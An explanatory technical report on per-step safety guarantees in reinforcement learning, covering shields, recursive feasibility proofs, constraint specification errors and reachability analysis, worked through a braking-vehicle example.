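# When per-step safety constraints in reinforcement learning can be guaranteed, and how they fail

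## What a per-step safety guarantee claims and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. An agent that does not yet know what an action does will sometimes try it to find out, which can be dangerous if the agent is driving a car. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts its methods into three groups: shaping the reward so that unsafe actions score badly, adding a separate cost that training must keep low, and blocking unsafe actions at the moment of execution. Blocking can come with a safety guarantee for every action, from the first day of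 training. The proof of this guarantee is short but depends on a fair number of conditions.

### States, actions and the filter

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states s, actions a, a reward, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state to a last step T.

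A vehicle that drives towards a wall will serve as the running example. Its state is the pair (d, v): the gap d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every half second the policy chooses an acceleration a between −5 and 3 m/s², and the vehicle holds that acceleration until the next choice. Ordinary kinematics then gives the transition:

v′ = v + 0.5a

d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a

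The vehicle cannot reverse. If braking would push the speed below zero, it stops partway through the half second and remains stopped, so v′ = 0 and d′ = d − v²/(2|a|). The gap must never fall below zero. From a gap of 20 m at 10 m/s, full braking leads to a gap of 15.625 m at 7.5 m/s, and full throttle leads to a gap of 14.625 m at 11.5 m/s. After one decision, the two outcomes differ by 1 m in position and 4 m/s in speed.

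A per-step constraint requires the action a executed in state s to satisfy h(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step. The actions that satisfy it form the admissible action set, A(s) = {a : h(s, a) ≤ 0}. When several constraints apply at once, h can be their maximum, which is at most zero exactly when all of them are. A constraint is valid if it never admits an action that is unsafe under the intended requirement and the system's true dynamics.

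A safety filter sits between the policy and the environment. It passes on the policy's proposed action if that action is in A(s), and otherwise substitutes one that is. For models with finitely many states, the filter is usually called a shield. Designs differ in how they find the substitute, and some restrict the policy's choice beforehand, but the guarantee has the same form in each case.

### Three claims that sound alike

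"The policy satisfies its safety constraint" can mean very different things. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) described seven common formulations and proved how they relate. Three claims matter most here.

The most popular safety constraint limits an average. Each step incurs a cost c(s, a), say 1 when the vehicle is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed a threshold ξ. With ξ = 0.01, a policy passes if it spends one step in the unsafe set in one episode out of a hundred, even if the vehicle crashes in that episode.

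A joint chance constraint instead requires the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state to be at most δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many requirements in robotics take this form, and that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.01 on the expected number also limits the probability to 0.01. The converse does not hold, because a policy that is unsafe for 50 steps in one episode out of a thousand has a 0.001 probability of an unsafe episode but an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per episode.

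The useful direction can also fail when costs are discounted. Wachi and colleagues need γ = 1 for the inequality, but expected-cost formulations usually discount later costs by a factor γ < 1 per step. Suppose γ = 0.95 and a policy enters the unsafe set in every episode, but only at step 100. Its discounted cost is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006, so it satisfies a limit of 0.01 even though it is certain to fail.

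A per-step guarantee claims that h(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t of every episode, or at least with probability one. The phrase "at every step" isn't enough to identify this guarantee, because Wachi and colleagues also list a formulation that limits the *expected* cost at each step separately, which lets individual episodes violate the limit as long as the average over episodes stays within it. Some per-step guarantees are stronger than probability one and hold whatever the environment does, even if wind, traffic or other drivers produce the worst possible outcome.

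An expected-cost limit applies to a policy's average over its episodes, whereas a per-step constraint applies to the present action. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) notes that an expected-cost limit reflects safety in aggregate and does not directly show whether the present action is pushing the system towards a future violation. Guarantees about averages can also cover training. The expected-cost algorithms in the 2024 survey mostly reach their safety level only after convergence, but Mestres and colleagues have since analysed a method that starts from a safe policy and, with high probability, keeps the violation of an expectation or probability constraint small throughout a fixed number of training updates. The remaining violation depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs behind them.

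Guaranteeing the stronger claim reduces performance. In a simulated delivery task from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind has a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell. Shields that allow a 3% or 5% risk let the drone fly between two buildings. The shield that allows no risk makes it fly all the way around them, which lowers its final reward. Whether the added safety justifies the lower reward depends on how much a crashed drone costs.

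### The one-step result

The executed action satisfies h(s, a) ≤ 0 if the admissible set A(s) is not empty and the filter passes all proposed actions in A(s) and replaces all others with actions from A(s).

The filter executes the proposed action if it lies in A(s) and otherwise executes a member of A(s). In both cases, the executed action satisfies the constraint by the definition of A(s). Tomashevskiy (2026) gives this proof in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* for a filter whose constraints change with driving conditions. His h is the maximum of three constraints, so the executed action satisfies all three.

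This result is close to a tautology. The proof does not use the transition function, so the result does not establish what the next state s′ will be or whether A(s′) will be nonempty.

A filter can enforce its constraint correctly at one step and still leave the agent with no admissible action at the next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone on a grid where wind can divert a move diagonally. From cell 3A, a move east ends in 4A or 4B. Neither is a building, so a constraint that forbids only moves that might end in a building allows it. In 4A the drone can go north or east, but the wind can turn either move into a collision with the building at 5B, so the admissible set is empty. Hao and colleagues distinguish the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy continues to satisfy them. Cell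 4A is in the safe set, but no policy can guarantee that the drone stays safe from there.

### The induction

The repair is to ask more of an action before admitting it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the action is verified safe and 0 otherwise. Let V(s) stand for the set of verified actions in state s. An action belongs to V(s) only if every state s′ that can follow it meets two requirements:

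- s′ is itself a safe state;
- V(s′) is not empty, so that a verified action exists there as well.

They then conclude in Proposition 1 that if the system starts in a safe state that has a verified action, some sequence of verified actions will keep it in safe states until the episode ends.

The proof shows by induction that, at every time step t up to the end, the state sₜ is safe and V(sₜ) is not empty. This holds at t = 0 because the system starts in such a state. If it holds at step t, then V(sₜ) contains a verified action, and the filter executes one. By the definition of "verified", every state that can follow is safe and has a verified action of its own. The actual next state sₜ₊₁ is one of those states, so the claim also holds at t + 1.

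In their one-line proof, Krasowski and colleagues write that φ(s, a) = 1 *if* the next state is safe and has a verified action, but the induction uses the converse, that φ(s, a) = 1 *only if* this is so. A safety function may reject safe actions, and practical ones often do, but it must never accept an unsafe one. They state this asymmetry in the text, so the result still holds, but a reader who implements the proof line literally could build a checker that accepts unsafe actions.

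The definition is also recursive, because whether an action is verified depends on whether verified actions exist one step later. The recursion can stop at the end of the episode, where the paper's definition requires only that the last state be safe, without a further verified action. This is harmless in a simulator but less so for a real vehicle, which may still be moving when the episode ends. The alternative is to use a controlled invariant set, a set of safe states in each of which some available action keeps the system inside the set. An action guaranteed to lead into the set is then verified without a time horizon, but finding such a set is a substantial problem in itself.

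Proposition 1 establishes only that a good sequence exists, but its proof works for *any* choice from V(sₜ) and doesn't depend on the policy. The policy can be half-trained, badly trained or random, as long as the filter determines the final action. The guarantee can therefore hold during training, and nobody needs to inspect the neural network that proposes the actions.

The one-step result can be used in the induction when the constraint accounts for later steps. If h(s, a) ≤ 0 holds exactly for the verified actions, then A(s) = V(s), and passing the check at one step ensures that an admissible action exists at the next. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

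### The conditions

Two sets of experiments suggest that safety depends heavily on whether the premises hold. Krasowski and colleagues tested their methods on simulated control tasks, stabilising a pendulum and a quadrotor, with a controlled invariant set computed for the purpose, and found no safety violations. Tomashevskiy tested his filter on simulated highway merging under shifting traffic and sensor noise, where the constraints depend on estimates. The filter cut the average violation count from 165.10 for an unconstrained agent to 1.55. The tasks differ too much to compare the methods fairly, but one would expect some violations to remain where a premise sometimes fails.

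The guarantee depends on a *valid constraint* because the proof shows only that every state is "safe" as the designer defined it. If the designer forgot a hazard, the induction still holds but the system can do harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot stop a vision system from misclassifying an object. Designers sometimes weaken the constraint deliberately. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice many specifications exclude unavoidable violations that other agents cause. The induction also covers only the states at each step, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that a sampled system needs attention between those instants as well. The braking vehicle never reverses, so the gap is smallest at the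 end of each half second and a check there covers the whole interval. A drone, however, can be clear of a pole at both ends of an interval and hit it in the middle.

Without a *verified start*, the induction has no base case. The filter may still steer the system into a state with a verified action, and the guarantee applies from then on, but this isn't certain to happen. For states outside the verified region, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined response such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. These measures are sensible, but no theorem shows that they keep the system safe.

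The one-step result assumes a *non-empty action set*, while the induction proves at each step that the set is non-empty, using the second requirement on s′. That part of the proof fails when a checker tests only whether the next state is safe, and the system then reaches a place like cell 4A through admissible actions alone. If no safe action exists in the first place, a designer cannot construct a shield, and the only advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to lower the requirement where possible.

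*An adequate model and adequate state information* are needed for the claim that "the actual next state is one of those states". If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the vehicle can land in a state that nobody checked. If the sensors misplace the wall, the filter uses the actions verified for the wrong state. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, which means that its predictions include everything the real system might do. A crude model can meet this requirement if its predictions are wide enough, but fewer actions can then be verified. They also assume that the agent observes the full state with bounded precision. The theorem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) similarly assumes that the difference between the true and estimated state stays inside a fixed error set until a perception failure, after which a prepared strategy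 takes over.

*Correct and timely enforcement* is the premise that the executed action belongs to V(sₜ). A filter's design can violate this premise. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a base filter that computes how much room would be left if braking began now. If the result is below a threshold, the filter blends the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. An equal blend of 3 and −5 m/s² is −1 m/s², which may or may not be admissible, so the blend needs its own check. Delay can also violate the premise. While the filter is computing, the motor most likely continues what it was doing before, and by the time the filter returns an action, the system has left the state for which that action was correct. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems in robots and vehicles, describes one remedy, which is to give each batch of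 proposed actions an expiry time, after which the system must revalidate or withhold the batch.

The remaining assumption is a *working fallback*. The induction establishes that a verified action exists, but the filter may not find it before the deadline. A fallback is a prepared action or controller that the filter can use without searching. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version for filters that plan several steps ahead. If the planner finds no solution at the current step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan, which ends in a safe set. Wang and colleagues build the whole guarantee around the fallback. Their filter has a fallback policy, a monitor that judges proposed actions, and a rule for intervening. It is recursively safe if the system starts in the fallback's invariant set, the filter rejects every proposal that fails the monitor, and the fallback always passes the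 monitor.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) stresses that a theorem of this kind holds for any fallback policy, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. A weak fallback therefore preserves the guarantee but shrinks the set of states in which the filter can let the learned policy act, possibly to nothing. It is dangerous for the monitor to overestimate the fallback, because the filter will then let the system enter states from which the fallback cannot recover it.

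## Writing a safety requirement as a constraint on actions

A filter can't evaluate the sentence "the vehicle must not hit the wall". Someone has to translate it into an inequality in d, v and a, and the induction then guarantees only that this inequality holds at every step. If the inequality doesn't rule out every collision, the vehicle can hit the wall even when every check passes.

### From the harm to the formula

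For the braking vehicle, the translation takes five steps.

1. Name the harm. The vehicle strikes the wall. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that an informal requirement not to collide leaves slack, because a reader could take it to allow collisions when the alternatives are worse. A formula has no slack, so the designer has to decide such cases in advance.
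2. Choose the state variables that determine the harm. Here they are the gap d and the speed v. If two situations agree in all the chosen variables but differ in which actions are safe, a variable is missing. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often add safety-relevant dimensions to the state that ordinary control would not need. A rule against returning to a place within ten steps, for instance, needs a record of recent places.
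3. Write the unsafe set. Here it contains every state with d < 0. In other problems the set may change over time, as when the obstacle moves.
4. Write the rule on actions by substituting the transition into the unsafe set. The next gap is d − 0.5v − 0.125a, which is non-negative exactly when a ≤ 8d − 4v. (This assumes that the vehicle doesn't stop within the half second.)
5. State the assumptions. The wall stands still, the vehicle carries out the chosen acceleration, and the measurements of d and v are correct.

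This translation contains a mistake. At a gap of 5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the rule allows any a ≤ 0. If the vehicle coasts, the gap shrinks to exactly zero and the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The formula classifies this state as safe because the gap isn't below zero. The unsafe set should have included contact at any speed above zero.

Even with that repair, the rule would cover only the next half second. At full braking the vehicle needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a better rule requires the gap after the action, d′, to be at least the stopping distance at the new speed, v′: h(s, a) = v′²/10 − d′ ≤ 0. From 5 m at 10 m/s, no action satisfies this rule because the crash is already unavoidable.

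### Rejecting too much and admitting too much

In each state, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish all actions, the subset that is safe, and the subset of safe actions that is verified. Suppose the vehicle is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Its acceleration can range from −5 to 3 m/s², and the safe actions are those from −5 to 0, which leave it room to stop. A designer unsure of the brakes might write the rule for a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 5, which makes the stopping distance v²/8. The verified actions then run only from −5 to about −1.9, so the filter rejects coasting even though it is safe.

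Rejecting safe actions reduces performance, here because the vehicle brakes earlier than it needs to. It can also leave the filter with no action to choose. If the vehicle starts 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, full braking stops it 1 m before the wall, but the cautious rule rejects even full braking, so the admissible set is empty.

Admitting an unsafe action is worse, because a single exception breaks the induction and voids the guarantee. It helps little if exceptions are rare among all possible actions, because the policy picks which actions to take. If driving faster brings more reward, training will tend to push the policy towards the unsafe actions that the filter wrongly allows.

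Validity concerns only this worse error. A constraint that rejects every action in every state is valid, and useless.

### Proxies and missing variables

Designers often constrain something easier to measure than the harm itself. Suppose a designer adapts the drivers' two-second rule and requires d ≥ 2v. At 15 m/s the rule is stricter than necessary, since it requires a gap of 30 m and the vehicle can stop in 22.5 m. But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and above 20 m/s it exceeds 2v. At 25 m/s a gap of 50 m satisfies the rule although the vehicle needs 62.5 m to stop, and testing only at city speeds would miss this failure.

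A sensor reading can also be a proxy. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) wrote collision rules for a simulated robot in terms of the distances measured by 23 lidar (laser) beams around it. For the most dangerous of their five policies, about one episode in a hundred still ended in a collision under the full shield. They attribute these collisions to the robot's partial view of its surroundings and say that more lidar sensors would prevent them. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart at a range of 2 m, so the corner of an obstacle can fit between them undetected.

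A missing state variable causes a different problem. Suppose the rule for the braking vehicle depends only on the gap, and the gap is 25 m. At 5 m/s, half a second of full throttle leaves a gap of 22.1 m and a stopping distance of 4.2 m, which is safe. At 15 m/s, it leaves a gap of 17.1 m and a stopping distance of 27.2 m, so the vehicle cannot avoid a crash. Because the rule ignores speed, it must either allow full throttle in both cases, which makes it invalid, or forbid it in both, which slows the vehicle needlessly at 5 m/s. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, so a designer who keeps adjusting it should check whether the rule lacks a variable.

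### A rule that binds in only part of the dangerous region

A small example in a December 2024 preprint by Kim, Corsi and colleagues contains an error that is easy to overlook. An agent at position x on a line takes a step a, which moves it to x + a. Its position must never fall below zero. The preprint encodes this requirement as the rule that whenever x is below 1, a must not be below −1.

At x = 0.5, the rule admits a = −0.8, since −0.8 is not below −1. The next position is −0.3.

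Substituting the transition into the requirement gives x + a ≥ 0, so the correct rule is a ≥ −x. In this report's notation, the constraint is h(x, a) = −x − a ≤ 0. At x = 0.5, for example, the agent may step back by at most 0.5. The preprint's rule uses a fixed limit of −1, so for every x between 0 and 1 it allows the unsafe steps from −1 up to −x. That limit is correct only at x = 1, which the rule's own condition excludes. If the agent can take larger steps, the rule also fails above x = 1, where it sets no limit. For example, it allows a = −2 at x = 1.5, which leads to −0.5.

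Kim and colleagues' method includes an automatic check for realizability, meaning that an action satisfying the specification always exists. The check would not catch this error, because a = 0 satisfies the faulty rule at every position. Weakening a rule can only enlarge the set of admissible actions, so a rule that admits too much is more likely than the correct one to pass a test for empty sets, and having no rule at all would also pass.

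The version published in 2025 corrects the example. It limits positions to 0 < x ≤ 1 and steps to between −1 and 1, and its rule says that if 0 < x ≤ 1, then a must not be below −x. (With steps limited in this way, the preprint's rule would never have rejected anything.)

The corrected rule still has a gap at x = 0. It allows a = −x, which takes the agent to exactly zero. The requirement allows that position, but the rule applies only when 0 < x, so nothing forbids a = −1 as the next step. Formally, x = 0 lies outside the example's state space, but the dynamics can still reach it.

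With a filter, the agent may often land exactly on x = 0, where the rule doesn't apply. Kim and colleagues' shield returns the admissible action closest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes −0.8 at x = 0.5, the shield returns −0.5, which puts the agent at zero. If the policy then proposes −0.8 again, the shield allows it and the agent ends up at −0.8. Writing the condition as 0 ≤ x, or dropping it, makes the rule apply at zero too.

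The paper's experiments use other rules, so none of this counts against them. Kim and colleagues call the requirement "highly simplified" and use it to introduce their notation. Still, if a published rule with one variable and one action can be wrong, there is good reason to suspect errors in a specification with dozens of rules.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

Many specifications have the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", written A → G. Kim and colleagues use this form in their next example, where A describes how the agent moves and G forbids it from returning to a region too soon. Some assumption is necessary because no action is safe if anything can happen next. But a logical implication is true whenever its first part is false, so once A fails, every behaviour satisfies the specification.

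Suppose that the wall is the back of a lorry, and assumption A is that the lorry is stationary. The vehicle is 12 m away, travelling at 10 m/s, and brakes fully, which would stop it 2 m short of a stationary lorry. If the lorry is reversing at 2 m/s, they collide after about 1.4 seconds, with the vehicle still moving at 2.9 m/s. The specification A → G is still true because A is false, and it would be true even if the vehicle had accelerated into the lorry.

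A run can also satisfy A → G because A fails after G does. If A means "the lorry never moves" and G means "the gap never falls below zero", then a run with a crash in the third second satisfies A → G as long as the lorry first moves in the tenth. A stricter form requires G to hold for as long as A has held so far, so this run would violate it.

A system may also be able to make its own assumption false. If A is the assumption that the car behind stays at least 20 m away, the vehicle can brake hard enough to bring that car closer. After that, the vehicle satisfies the specification whatever it does. Designers should therefore avoid assumptions that the system's own actions can break, or at least require sensible behavior from the system after they break.

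### Legal and passive safety

Assumptions about other people are the hardest to justify. A parked car cannot stop someone from driving into it, so a requirement of no collisions cannot be met if other drivers may do anything. Designers usually require only that the system not *cause* the harm.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety to mean that the vehicle never causes an accident, however others behave within the traffic rules. Its method is a safety filter for the paths that an existing planner proposes. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a more recent planner for streets with hidden road users. It gives an informal safety argument under two stated assumptions, that the vehicle starts with a safe plan and that the predicted set of places includes everywhere others could reach. In practice, the planner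 also uses traffic rules to limit this set, so a driver who breaks the rules may reach places outside it, in which case the argument no longer applies.

Suppose a left turn takes 4 seconds and the speed limit is 50 km/h. An oncoming car that obeys the limit covers at most 56 m in that time, so a legal-safety check can allow the turn if the nearest car is 56 m away. A driver at 70 km/h covers that distance in 2.9 seconds and reaches the vehicle in the middle of its turn, even though the vehicle was safe by the definition. A designer who knows that drivers on that road often speed can assume 70 km/h instead, but the vehicle will then wait longer to turn.

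Passive safety instead requires that the robot never collide while it is moving. Mitsch and colleagues proved this for their models with very few assumptions about obstacles, mainly a maximum speed. Passive safety does not require the robot to stop somewhere sensible. A robot that halts right in front of a forklift is passively safe, even if the forklift cannot avoid hitting it.

They therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to avoid the collision. This also requires knowing how quickly the others react and how hard they can brake. A forklift at 3 m/s that reacts within 1 second and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 m to stop, so a friendly robot has to stop at least that far away, whereas a passively safe one could stop 1 m away. Another variant, passive orientation safety, allows for limited sensors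 by making the robot responsible only for part of its surroundings, such as its front and sides, so anyone who hits it from behind is at fault.

These are reasonable ways to assign responsibility, but they don't measure how often people get hurt. Under any of them, a system can have zero violations and still be in collisions. Anyone comparing two systems needs to know whether the reported number counts all collisions or only those that the definition blames on the system. For a stationary obstacle such as a wall, the two counts are the same because, as Mitsch and colleagues put it, the robot is to blame for every such collision.

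### Tests that expose a wrong constraint

The most direct test is to simulate the harm itself, with code that doesn't use the constraint. For the vehicle, this means tracking the bumper and the wall and recording any contact at speed. If the simulator instead records a collision whenever h(s, a) > 0, it will repeat all the filter's errors. An episode in which harm occurs even though h(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step is a counterexample to the guarantee. To find the cause, the tester can replay the episode with the transition that the filter assumes. If the harm still occurs, the formula is wrong; otherwise, the model or an assumption probably is.

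Random trials find large errors quickly. If a tester draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and a uniformly between −1 and 1, a quarter of the draws take the agent below zero under the preprint's rule. Random draws practically never reveal the gap in the corrected rule, because it occurs only at exactly x = 0. Running the agent with the filter on soon reveals it, because the filter moves the agent to that point. Krasowski and colleagues describe the general effect. A filter that picks the closest verified action replaces every rejected action with one on the boundary of the verified set, so the agent tries boundary actions disproportionately often. The rule therefore needs testing both alone and with its filter.

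Boundary cases also need tests of their own:

- states and actions where h(s, a) is exactly zero, such as a vehicle that reaches the wall while still moving;
- points where a rule's condition switches on or off, such as x = 0 and x = 1;
- the extremes of each variable, since the two-second rule fails only above 20 m/s.

Counting how often the filter intervenes is also a useful check. If it never rejects an action, even from a random policy, the constraint may well be vacuous, as the preprint's rule is when steps lie between −1 and 1.

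Simulation can't confirm the assumptions, because the simulator is usually built on the same ones. Mitsch and colleagues note that testing and simulation can reveal errors but can't show that there are none, while a formal proof can show that there are none in the model but not that the model is realistic. Someone has to ask of each assumption what could make it false, how the system would detect that, and what it would do then.

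Some assumptions can be monitored while the system runs. In the lorry example, the predicted gap after half a second of full braking is 7.6 m. The measured gap is 6.6 m, which shows that the supposed wall is moving. The vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, so detecting the error doesn't prevent the collision. To prevent it, the designer would have had to allow for a moving obstacle in the constraint from the start.

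## Finding the states from which a safe action always exists

In the braking example, the gap after each action must be at least the stopping distance, a rule that accounts for what happens beyond the next half second. The rule came from a simple braking formula. Most systems have no such formula, so a designer has to compute the states from which a safe action always exists.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

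Suppose the filter admits any action that keeps the next gap above zero. The vehicle is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. After half a second the gap will be between 19.6 m (full throttle) and 20.6 m (full braking), so the filter admits every action. But the vehicle needs 20²/10 = 40 m to stop. Even if the policy brakes fully from the start, the run goes as follows:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Largest possible next gap (m) |
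|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 20.625 |
| 0.5 | 20.625 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 15 | 5.625 |
| 1.5 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 0 |

At 1.5 s no action keeps the next gap above zero, so the admissible set is empty. Half a second later the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. Every action taken up to 1.5 s passed the check, and no better action was available at any of those steps.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trap for a car that follows another and must keep a positive distance at the next step only. They call a state *initially feasible* if the constraint can be satisfied from it now, and *endlessly feasible* if this remains true forever, whichever constraint-satisfying choices the policy makes. They also prove that, among constraints weaker than the full safety requirement, loosening the constraint never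 enlarges the endlessly feasible region and may shrink it. A looser constraint can be satisfied from more states now, but it also allows more actions that may lead to states where it can no longer be satisfied.

The endlessly feasible region is empty for the rule "next gap above zero". Even from a standstill 100 m away, the vehicle can set off and coast without breaking the rule until it is a millimetre from the wall and moving too fast to stop in time.

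### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The remedy is to start from the harm and reason backwards. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give a compact version for finitely many states. Let U be the set of unsafe states, and let Δ(s, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state s with positive probability. For an episode that visits H states, set U_H = U. Then, for each earlier step h,

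U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ {s : for every action a, Δ(s, a) contains a state in U_{h+1}}.

The recursion adds a state if every action from it might lead into the set. An action a is safe in state s at step h if Δ(s, a) contains no state in U_{h+1}.

A system with four states and two actions shows how this works. State 4 is unsafe. "1 or 3" means that the action can lead to either state, and the agent cannot control which.

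| State | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 4 (unsafe) | 4 | 4 |

1. The set starts as {4}.
2. In state 3, both actions might lead to 4, so state 3 joins the set. State 2 does not join yet, because neither of its actions reaches 4 directly.
3. Now the set is {3, 4}. In state 2, moving right leads to 3 and moving left might, so state 2 joins as well.
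4. Now the set is {2, 3, 4}. In state 1, moving left leads back to 1, which is outside the set. Nothing changes, and the recursion stops.

Only state 1 is safe, and left is its only safe action. A filter that only checked whether the next state could be 4 would also allow right in state 1 and then both actions in state 2, but it would allow no action in state 3.

Every round either adds a state or ends the computation, so with finitely many states the computation must finish. Stopping sooner can make sense if the episode is short. In an episode that visits only two states, state 2 is a safe start because the episode ends before the agent can reach state 4. For a robot that keeps operating after the episode, it is wrong to call state 2 safe, and the recursion should run until nothing changes.

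Xiong and colleagues prove that some policy avoids every unsafe state throughout the episode exactly when the starting state lies outside U₁. They have to assume that it does, because an agent that starts in state 3 may reach an unsafe state by chance, whatever algorithm it uses.

Under the recursion, an action is bad if any of its possible outcomes is bad, however improbable. Classical shields use the same criterion, while *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that tolerate a limited risk. The strict criterion can be impractical. Ganai, Gong and colleagues point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in a random environment, even the best policy may have some chance of a violation from much of the state space.

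### Controlled invariant sets

The states that the recursion leaves out form a controlled invariant set S, meaning that each state in S has at least one action that keeps the system in S whatever the outcome.

The states that the recursion never adds form the *largest* controlled invariant set. They form a controlled invariant set because each has an action that leads only to states that were also never added. Otherwise, the recursion would have added the state. The set is the largest because no state that the recursion did add can belong to any controlled invariant set. Suppose a state was added in round 5. Whatever the agent does, the next state might be one from round 4 or earlier, the one after that from round 3 or earlier, and so on down to an unsafe state, and no policy can rule this out.

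A system can have many controlled invariant sets. In the braking example, the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0 form one, because a parked vehicle can stay parked, but a filter that kept the vehicle in this set would never let it move. With a larger set, the filter leaves the policy more freedom, so designers look for the largest set they can compute.

### The safe set of the braking vehicle

The vehicle has infinitely many states, so a computer can't go through them one by one. The recursion can be simplified, though, because full braking always gives both the largest next gap and the lowest next speed. If full braking leads into the unsafe set, every other action does too, so only full braking needs checking.

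Start with the states in which d < 0. After k rounds, the set contains every state whose gap is smaller than the distance the vehicle covers in k half-seconds of full braking. At 20 m/s, the threshold grows like this:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe below (m) | 9.4 | 17.5 | 24.4 | 30 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 40 |

After eight rounds the threshold stays at 40 m, because the vehicle stops after 4 seconds of braking and travels no farther. The same calculation at other speeds gives the safe set d ≥ v²/10.

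The first round also corrects the earlier mistake about contact at speed. Any moving vehicle at d = 0 will be past the wall half a second later, so the recursion adds that state to the unsafe set without a separate rule.

It is easy to confirm that the set is controlled invariant. In half a second of full braking from speed v, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by 0.5v − 0.625 metres. Their difference, d − v²/10, therefore stays the same, and if it was non-negative before, it still is. (Below 2.5 m/s the vehicle stops within the half second, after v²/10 metres.)

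An action is admissible if the next state lies in the safe set. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the next speed is 20 + 0.5a and the next gap is 35 − 0.125a, so the condition is

(20 + 0.5a)²/10 ≤ 35 − 0.125a,

which simplifies to a² + 85a + 200 ≤ 0. Within the vehicle's range, this leaves accelerations from −5 to about −2.42 m/s². Coasting fails, because it leads to a gap of 35 m at a speed that needs 40 m. The one-step rule would have allowed even full throttle.

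If the filter returns −2.42, the vehicle lands on the boundary of the safe set. From there, full braking is the only admissible action until the vehicle stops with its bumper against the wall. The admissible set is never empty, as the theorem guarantees, but slightly weaker braking would cause a crash.

Looking a few steps ahead does not replace the full recursion. A planner that only checks whether it can avoid the wall for the next five steps accepts a 35 m gap at 20 m/s, because the threshold after five rounds of the recursion is 34.4 m. Yang and colleagues show this failure in their own emergency-braking task, where the planner looked five steps ahead with no condition on the plan's final state. By the fourth step of the run, a violation was unavoidable and the planner could only brake as hard as possible.

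### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The recursion answers yes or no for each state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the corresponding method in control theory, computes a number. Give each state a margin ℓ(s) that is negative exactly in the unsafe states; for the vehicle, ℓ can be the gap d. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. When the next state is a known function f(s, a), the value satisfies the equation

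V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives in this form. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one later, and the best action makes the later one as large as possible. If a program starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side over and over, the states with V < 0 after k rounds are the ones that the recursion has collected by then.

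For the vehicle, V = d − v²/10. At 45 m from the wall and 20 m/s, V is 5, so full braking would stop the vehicle 5 m short of the wall. At 30 m and the same speed, V is −10, so the vehicle would need 10 m more to stop.

When wind or another driver can interfere, the calculation becomes a game in which the controller maximises the smallest margin and the disturbance minimises it. In continuous time, the equation is a partial differential equation, which a solver approximates on a grid of states. The states from which the controller can't prevent failure make up the backward reachable tube. As Wang and colleagues note, the solution also provides a controller that keeps the system inside the safe set, and this controller can serve as the fallback.

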